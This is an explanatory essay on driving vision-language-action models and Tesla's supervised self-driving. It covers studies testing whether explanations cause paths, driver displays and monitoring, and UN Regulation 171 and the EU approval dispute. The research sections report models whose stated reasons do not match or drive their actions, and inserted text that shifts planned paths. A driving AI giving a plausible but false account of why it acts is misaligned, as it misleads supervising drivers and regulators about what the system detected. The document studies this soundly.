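Some driving software now gives explanations in sentences. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and produces both text and a path for the car. Wayve, a British company, launched an early example, LINGO-1, in September 2023. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator*, the company trained it on its expert drivers' commentary as they drove. "Open-loop" means the model commented on the driving without controlling the car. It had therefore learned the kinds of reasons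 human drivers give, which may differ from the reasons for what Wayve's car did. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Fortune (2023) that LINGO-1 was "not perfect".

Its successor, LINGO-2, also drives. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, the system turns camera images into tokens, the small units of data that a language model processes, and adds the car's speed and route. The language model then produces a path and a commentary.

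A driving model can produce both language and actions without the two agreeing. In the abstract of *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's answers could be inconsistent with its behaviour. To align the two, they trained their model on a task they call Action Dreaming, a form of instruction following.

The chipmaker NVIDIA tried to solve the problem through its training data. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its driving model, criticises earlier collections of explanations as vague or superficial because they described the scene without linking it to what the car did. Each explanation in NVIDIA's collection, Chain of Causation, is tied to one driving decision and includes only the factors behind it.

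A later version, Alpamayo 1.5, uses a language model with 8.2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to write the explanation and a second network with 2.3 billion to produce 64 points for the car to follow over the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) gives an example: "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones." NVIDIA presents these sentences mainly as a tool for developers and says the model explicitly explains its driving decisions.

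The second network can use the images as well as the sentence. In simplified form:

sentence = *g*(images)

path = *f*(images, sentence)

Even if *f* ignored the sentence, the sentence and the path could agree most of the time, because both depend on the same images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, makes the same point. Motional's concept-based planner was stricter, because the last layer of its main version could use only the named concepts.

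### Does the stated reason produce the path?

Researchers can test this by changing the sentence while keeping the images the same, then checking whether the path changes. The studies below measured the software's behaviour, not drivers' awareness, trust or interventions.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber's self-driving group, tested ORION in a simulator. ORION is a driving model that answers questions about the scene before choosing a path. It looked trustworthy at first, because its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its actions in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene.

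The researchers then took text that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it almost as much (0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres, so the meaning of the text apparently did not cause the change.

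Alpamayo 1.5 responded more sensibly. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text describing a car ahead, though the road was empty, the simulated vehicle travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds. Text telling it to accelerate lengthened its planned path slightly. The researchers warn that the simulator's images differed from those the model had trained on, so it probably relied more on the text than it would on a real road.

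The effect was smaller with recordings of real traffic. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the stated decision, for example by changing left to right. This moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than rephrasing the sentence did. The shift was about a fifth as large as when they blanked the cameras. In a single scene that Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) examined in *CausalDriveBench*, replacing the text did not change the model's path. Together, the results suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's sentences have some influence on its path, which varies with the scene and is weaker when the images are clear.

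A model's text can also describe the car's path accurately without causing it. AutoVLA, another model that Manalu and colleagues tested, went in the stated direction in 187 of the 202 scenes where its text stated left or right. Yet deleting the text changed the path more than reversing the stated decision did. A driver could use the text to predict AutoVLA's turns, but not to find out why it was turning.

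Alpamayo 1.5 did what it said in only 71 of 155 such scenes, no better than chance. This may be partly due to how the researchers measured direction. They used the side on which the path ended, so on a road that bent right, a car that correctly nudged left within its lane could still end up to the right of where it started.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) took lanes into account when judging 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations, which they collected with the matching paths. They judged a third unreliable, usually because the explanation described something that was not there or that the images did not support. For example, one described a vehicle as ahead when it was in the next lane. Explanations for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but explanations for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

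Even when the explanation was reliable, the path did not match it in 26 of 100 cases. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The researchers chose scenes for variety, and one person did most of the labelling, so these are not error rates for ordinary driving. But they suggest that a car could alert the driver when its explanation and path disagree. Even a perfect detector of these mismatches would give many false alarms, because 19 of the 26 mismatched paths were safe.

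*Lost in Fog* (2026) found that disturbing the sensor data of the earlier Alpamayo R1 shifted its path 5.3 times as far when its explanation also changed as when the explanation stayed the same. The disturbance could have altered both separately, so this does not show that the explanation controlled the path. A sudden change of explanation could still be a useful sign of trouble.

A car's driving can improve without its explanations improving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two training stages of Alpamayo on 200 samples. Further training often improved the path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. A driver who had learned how far to believe the car's explanations might therefore have to relearn this after a software update.

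### One missed pedestrian, three explanations

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling through a town at 50 km/h. A pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead, and a bus is stopped in the lane 80 metres ahead. The car has detected the bus but not the pedestrian, and it begins to brake gently to stop just before the bus. If the driver does nothing, the car will still be doing about 35 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

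| Explanation | What an attentive driver could infer |
|---|---|
| Vague: "Slowing for road user ahead" | Very little. The message fits both the pedestrian and the bus, and the driver will probably assume that it means the pedestrian. |
| Specific: "Slowing for bus ahead" | The car may not have detected the pedestrian, or may have detected both and named only the bus. Either way, there is a reason to doubt it. |
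| Wrong: "Slowing for pedestrian ahead" | That the car has detected the pedestrian and will stop in time, which is false. |

The third message could come from a language model that recognises the pedestrian in the camera image while the part that plans the path does not respond to them. It is the most dangerous of the three because the driver's only check is to look up, and a driver who does so will see a pedestrian and conclude that the car is right. An error such as "Slowing for cyclist ahead" on a street with no cyclist would be safer, since the driver could see that something was wrong.

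The braking is a clue in all three cases. Stopping before the pedestrian would take twice the car's current deceleration, and an experienced driver might feel that it is braking too gently. But a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 32 of the 40 metres to stop, not counting the car's own braking. That leaves roughly 0.6 seconds to read the message, compare it with the road and decide. The driver should brake for the pedestrian without waiting to find out what the car has detected.

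## Supervised driving on public roads: what drivers are told and what regulators require

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on city streets and motorways. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise at all times. Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, and EU countries may vote on 15 December on whether to allow it across the bloc. Its display already shows owners what the car detects and plans, so the system is a good case for studying what ordinary drivers learn from their cars and what regulators require carmakers to tell them.

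### What the driver sees

The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's Model Y owner's manual describes a touchscreen picture of the road and the vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and kerbs the car has detected. On its support page, Tesla tells drivers to look for a blue line representing the car's path. The picture and the line resemble the two displays that Wang and colleagues tested, but they appear on a screen rather than over the road.

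| On the screen | What the driver learns | Does it give a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| "Self-Driving" or a steering wheel in blue | The system is on | No |
| Picture of nearby road users and kerbs, some highlighted | What the car has detected | Only if the driver infers one |
| Blue line | Where the car means to go | No |
| Pile of debris | The car has detected something it cannot identify | Only if the driver infers one |
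| Speed profile, such as "Hurry" | How briskly the car will drive | In general, but not for a particular action |
| Warning to pay attention | The driver has to look up or respond | No |

Nearly all of this information is about what the car has detected and what it will do. If the car slows down while the screen shows a pedestrian ahead, the driver will infer that it is slowing for the pedestrian. That inference will usually be right, but Motional's safety driver made a similar one about a cyclist and was wrong.

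An older manual, Tesla's *Model S Owner's Manual*, has a clearer example of a why message. It describes Navigate on Autopilot, an earlier feature that changed lanes to prepare for an exit, to go faster or to leave the left-most lane when the car was not passing anyone. A message notified the driver when the route required a lane change. The driver could check that reason against the map, but the message did not indicate whether the next lane was clear.

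*All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, a guide from the independent website Not Tesla App, describes the debris symbol, a pile that the car draws the same way whatever the object's real shape. The symbol resembles the steady marker for an unidentified object that might have helped in Tempe, but the driver must be looking at the screen to notice it.

When the motorway driver's car brakes for a shadow, the screen might show an obstacle where the road is empty, which would give the driver good reason to press the accelerator. But the driver has to look away from the road to check, while the car is braking hard with a lorry behind. If the car misses a pedestrian, the driver has to notice that the pedestrian is absent from a small picture off to one side. This is probably harder than noticing it with the augmented reality that Wang and colleagues tested, and even that did not clearly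 improve takeovers.

### Owners who use it for most of their driving

Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco, estimates that he relies on Tesla's Full Self-Driving about 95 per cent of the time. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reports that Uber's app, which tracks braking and acceleration, gave him a score of 98 per cent with the system, up from 70. His estimate can't be generalised to other owners, but it does show that an owner can spend most of a working day supervising, much longer than the half hour in which Volvo's drivers grew used to their car.

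A good score for smoothness doesn't show how well a driver would intervene. Studies of other cars give little reason to assume that Tesla owners would intervene well. In Volvo's study, drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, and Kim found that people on real roads became confused about which mode their car was in. Neither study involved Tesla's current software, which may fail less often and so give drivers less practice at catching failures.

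Tesla used to check on drivers by requiring them to move the steering wheel slightly from time to time, but now relies mainly on a camera in the cabin. Notebookcheck reported that the car went back to the steering wheel check when the camera could not see well enough, for instance because the driver wore sunglasses and a low-brimmed hat. The camera is probably the better check, since a driver can nudge the wheel while reading a phone.

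In the 2024 release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*, Tesla warned drivers, "Do not become complacent." Drivers who ignored several warnings received a "strikeout", which switched the system off for the rest of the trip, and five strikeouts led to a suspension. According to Notebookcheck, Tesla forgave one strikeout for each seven-day period without another. A driver who received one every two weeks would therefore never have reached five. The rules were aimed at people who persistently looked away, and a complacent driver who kept their eyes on the road would not have received a strikeout.

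### Safety claims and the instruction to stay attentive

In its *Article 39* dashboard, a set of safety statistics for European regulators, Tesla claims "equivalent or superior safety performance". The statistics cover collisions in North America, driving in European conditions and fixed test routes in six major European cities. Tesla also says that the system cannot replace an attentive driver.

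The two statements are compatible, because crash statistics for a supervised car measure the car and its driver together:

crash rate = rate of dangerous errors × share of them that the driver fails to correct

Better software can make a supervised car more dangerous if it leads drivers to pay less attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 kilometres and drivers miss one in 100, causing one crash per million kilometres. If an update reduces the errors to one every 100,000 kilometres but drivers relax and miss one in five, there will be one crash every 500,000 kilometres, which is twice the original rate.

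Tesla's figures may therefore be good partly because its drivers are attentive, in which case they don't justify letting drivers be less attentive. The figures also can't show what the display contributes. A driver might have caught an error because of the screen, by watching the road, or despite being distracted by the screen, and each case would be recorded as a kilometre without a crash.

Tesla's advertising makes the two messages harder to reconcile. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla video of a 93-year-old woman who uses the company's self-driving system to run errands and visit her family. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has written that the system "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". Brian White, a lawyer who handles car crashes, objected that slow reactions, poor vision or memory problems would make such drivers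 "a poor backup for the software".

Musk could still be right about many older drivers. One who supervises imperfectly may be safer with the system than driving without it, and far more mobile than without a car. Researchers would have to compare similar drivers with and without the system to find out, because an average over all Tesla owners does not isolate its effect on older drivers.

### What Regulation No. 171 requires the driver to be shown

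*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains the main international rules for such systems. It applies to "driver control assistance systems", which are Level 2. The clause numbers below refer to the original version, which entered into force in September 2024.

| What a supervisor needs to know | What the car must provide | Clause |
|---|---|---|
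| Whether the system is on | A status display that the driver cannot confuse with that of an automated driving system | 5.5.4.1.1, 5.5.4.1.7 |
| What the car has detected | The speed limit it has determined, but no general display of road users or obstacles | 5.3.7.4.2 |
| What it will do | Notice of coming manoeuvres, where possible at least three seconds ahead if the car initiates them | 5.5.4.1.1, 5.5.4.1.9.1 |
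| Why it will do it | Nothing in general | – |
| Whether it is near its limits | Notice of any limit that it detects or is approaching | 5.5.4.1.1, 5.3.5.5 |
| What the driver has to do | A message when a specific action is needed | 5.5.4.1.1 |

The duty to announce manoeuvres is narrow, because clause 2.10 defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Braking for a shadow doesn't meet that definition, so the motorway driver has no specific right to be told even "Car is braking". The nearest requirement is in clause 5.5.4.1.6, which says messages must "encourage driver understanding of system's intended control outputs", but this wording is so general that a carmaker could satisfy it in many ways.

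Under the regulation, the car may propose a manoeuvre only if there is a "justifiable reason" (5.3.7.2.3.4), and it must not begin a manoeuvre that the driver has confirmed if the reason has since disappeared (5.3.7.2.3.5). No clause in this part requires the car to tell the driver the reason. The closest requirement, in 6.1.1.1, is that a car exceeding the normal limit on sideways acceleration must display information about the driving situation that may make this necessary, such as a sharp bend.

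The speed limit is an exception. The car must continuously display the limit it has determined, and the driver can compare it with the roadside sign. If the sign shows 50 and the screen shows 80, the driver has discovered an error before it does any harm. The car also uses this limit to control its speed unless the driver has set a different maximum (5.3.7.4.5), so the display is much closer to a faithful explanation than most dashboard messages. Cars could display the pedestrians and obstacles they detect in the same way, but the regulation doesn't require it.

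Silent failures are harder to regulate. If the car cannot detect one of its own limits, the manufacturer has to document this and convince the approval authority that the car is still safe (5.3.5.4). The driver learns about the system's limits from the manual, videos or website (5.6). According to the introduction, nobody can guarantee that drivers will read and understand this material. Some of Volvo's drivers hit the obstacle even after a class on such limits.

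Clause 5.6 also prohibits manufacturers from describing a system in ways that would mislead customers about its capabilities, limits or level of automation. According to the introduction, marketing should also avoid terms that national authorities have judged misleading. "Full Self-Driving" is an obvious candidate because the system does not legally drive itself, although the Dutch authority first approved it under that name with "Supervised" added.

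### What the car has to check

Under clause 5.5.4.2.1.1, the car must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away at more than 10 km/h, the slowest permitted sequence is:

| Time looking away | The car's response at the latest | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Request to look at the road | 153 metres |
| 8 seconds | Stronger request with sound or vibration | 244 metres |
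| 13 seconds | Instruction to take control | 397 metres |
| 18 seconds | Start of an automatic safe stop | 550 metres |

Manufacturers may warn drivers sooner than the rules require. The required warning, after five seconds, would not have helped much in Tempe, because the operator looked up at about that moment anyway, too late to stop the car.

After a warning, a 200-millisecond glance at the road can count as re-engagement (5.5.4.2.5.2.1), if that is enough for the situation. The manufacturer must have some way of dealing with a driver who repeatedly looks away for short periods (5.5.4.2.5.3). This prevents drivers from relying on repeated brief glances at the road to avoid warnings, but 200 milliseconds is still very little time to understand a junction.

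The dashboard does not count as a place the driver needs to look (5.5.4.2.5.2). A driver who spends five seconds reading an explanation there must receive the same warning as one who spends five seconds looking at a phone. The rule seems sensible, given how long people looked at displays in the study by Cai and colleagues. A dashboard display that takes several seconds to interpret therefore conflicts with the monitoring rules, so carmakers have good reason to use short spoken messages or graphics overlaid on the driver's view of the road.

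UNECE acknowledges in its introduction that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less closely they may supervise it. It also says that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A camera would have recorded most of the drivers who crashed in Volvo's study as attentive in the last two seconds. It can show that a driver is looking towards a pedestrian, but not whether the driver expects to have to brake or knows that the car has failed to detect the pedestrian.

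### The approval dispute in Europe

Tesla's system did not fully comply with Regulation No. 171, mainly because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads. Amendments have since loosened the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises one, now adopted, that allows cars to initiate manoeuvres and to skip requests to hold the wheel. Tesla instead used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers technology that existing rules don't allow for and requires the manufacturer to demonstrate an equivalent level of safety.

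The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted FSD Supervised provisional approval on 10 April 2026 after more than a year and a half of testing. It argued that the car's "continuous strict monitoring" of the driver made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* described the system more cautiously as "at least as safe". RDW had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving.

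The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, was not convinced by the case for approving FSD Supervised. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, it asked RDW to publish its evidence and to explain how the car judges that a driver's hands are "available" when they are not on the wheel. It also asked what the system adds to the safety of the automatic emergency braking already required in new cars. In a later letter to ministers, ETSC asked how anyone had assessed overreliance "over months of ordinary use, not on a test track".

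That last question matters most for passivity. Tests by alert professionals can show how often the software fails, but not how owners will behave after months with hardly any failures. Electrek (2026) reports that the testing programme also included more than 13,000 rides with customers. A short ride in a new kind of car is also a poor test of complacency, because novelty tends to keep people interested.

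The hands-off rule may matter less than the dispute suggests, because holding the wheel did not measurably reduce crashes on Volvo's test track. But drivers who already have their hands on the wheel can respond sooner once they decide to act.

A separate dispute in June concerned safety figures that Tesla had given to regulators. *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised the figures. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it. For its assessment, it had compared test cars using the system in Europe with recent Teslas without it, and its own experts had reviewed the analysis. This is a better comparison than one between new Teslas and the average car, but it does not establish whether the people in the test cars supervised the system as owners would.

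RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The explanation does not define "relevant". Even if there had been no serious crashes at all, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit of the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence, at about three divided by the distance:

3 / 24 million = 1 per 8 million kilometres

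Fatal crashes in western Europe are far rarer than that, so the figure is enough to rule out a disastrous system but not to show that this one prevents deaths. It also averages only 600 kilometres per car, which is early in an owner's experience. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that by late November, RDW said it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April. Tesla was sending RDW monthly reports, although the rules normally require only yearly ones.

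National authorities objected most strongly to speeding. Tesla let drivers set the car to exceed the limit by up to 50 per cent, and the Swedish Transport Administration urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed this option (Claims Journal, 2026). A Finnish official quoted in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* was surprised that Tesla might allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Finland nevertheless recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November.

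By then Tesla had made several concessions. It changed the name, with the new name now shown on the car's display and in the manual, and cut the speed margin to 10 per cent. Jakobi (2026) adds in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the margin resets to zero whenever the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and that attention warnings come earlier. The European Commission still wanted further technical changes in early December.

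The new name may slightly improve drivers' mental models, and earlier warnings should help those who look away. None of the reported concessions gives drivers more information about what the car has detected or why it acts.

The vote could go either way, but Tesla's chances have improved. France, long one of the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. About a dozen have accepted the system nationally, but most are small. Jakobi reports that the national approvals will lapse after six months if the proposal fails.

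ETSC has asked governments to wait for credible evidence from Dutch roads. The case for waiting is strongest if that evidence includes how drivers behave. Another year of data on kilometres driven, without a definition of a relevant incident, would settle much less.

### No duty to show that explanations work

Clause 5.1.2 requires manufacturers to prevent overreliance and make sure that drivers know which mode the car is in. Manufacturers demonstrate this by meeting the rules on messages and monitoring in 5.5.4, so the evidence that drivers understand the car is that it has the required displays and warnings. Clauses 5 to 9 do not require tests of whether people with the displays catch more errors than people without them.

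The regulation requires the car's actions to remain controllable, taking the driver's reaction time into account (5.3.6.1). This protects drivers from sudden movements that nobody could correct. But a driver who is waiting for the car to act, as Volvo's high-trust drivers were, can have a very different reaction time from one who expects to act.

The regulation also does not require an explanation to give the car's actual reason for acting. It requires messages to be "unambiguous, timely" and not confusing (5.5.4.1.2). The message "Slowing for pedestrian ahead" could meet that requirement even if the car was slowing for a bus and the pedestrian had no effect on its plan. An authority might object that such a message confuses drivers, but it would first have to discover the mismatch, and the regulation sets no test for one.

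Reports after approval have the same gap. Under clause 7.2.3.1, manufacturers must report serious crashes, automatic stops after the driver failed to respond, and times the system switched itself off, but not how often drivers overrode the car. Clause 2.27 counts a crash as safety-critical only if someone needed medical help or the car's airbags or similar protection deployed, so if a driver braked just in time for a pedestrian the car had missed, the event would not appear in these reports.

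Authorities can agree with the manufacturer on additional data, and driver overrides would be a good first choice. The number of overrides alone would be hard to interpret, because a fall could mean better software or more passive drivers. RDW would also need to know what the car had been about to do before each override. Engineers could replay a sample of drives, identify the errors that drivers needed to correct, and estimate the share that drivers missed. They could then compare that share across cars with different displays.

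### The United States checks afterwards

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authorities investigate problems once the cars are on the road, so Tesla didn't need the advance approval it is seeking in Europe. RDW also warns that the American and European versions of the software are not directly comparable, so neither Hashimi's experience nor American crash figures can simply be applied to Dutch roads.

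Osmonbekov reports that Tesla added "Supervised" to the name of its driving system after California regulators accused it of misleading customers. In 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million after finding Autopilot, its more basic system, partly responsible for a fatal crash.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has been investigating reports that cars using Full Self-Driving ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It initially identified six crashes at red lights, four of which caused injuries. The agency is asking "whether there was prior warning or adequate time for the driver to respond". This is the right question to ask about a supervising driver, but American regulators are asking it only after the crashes.
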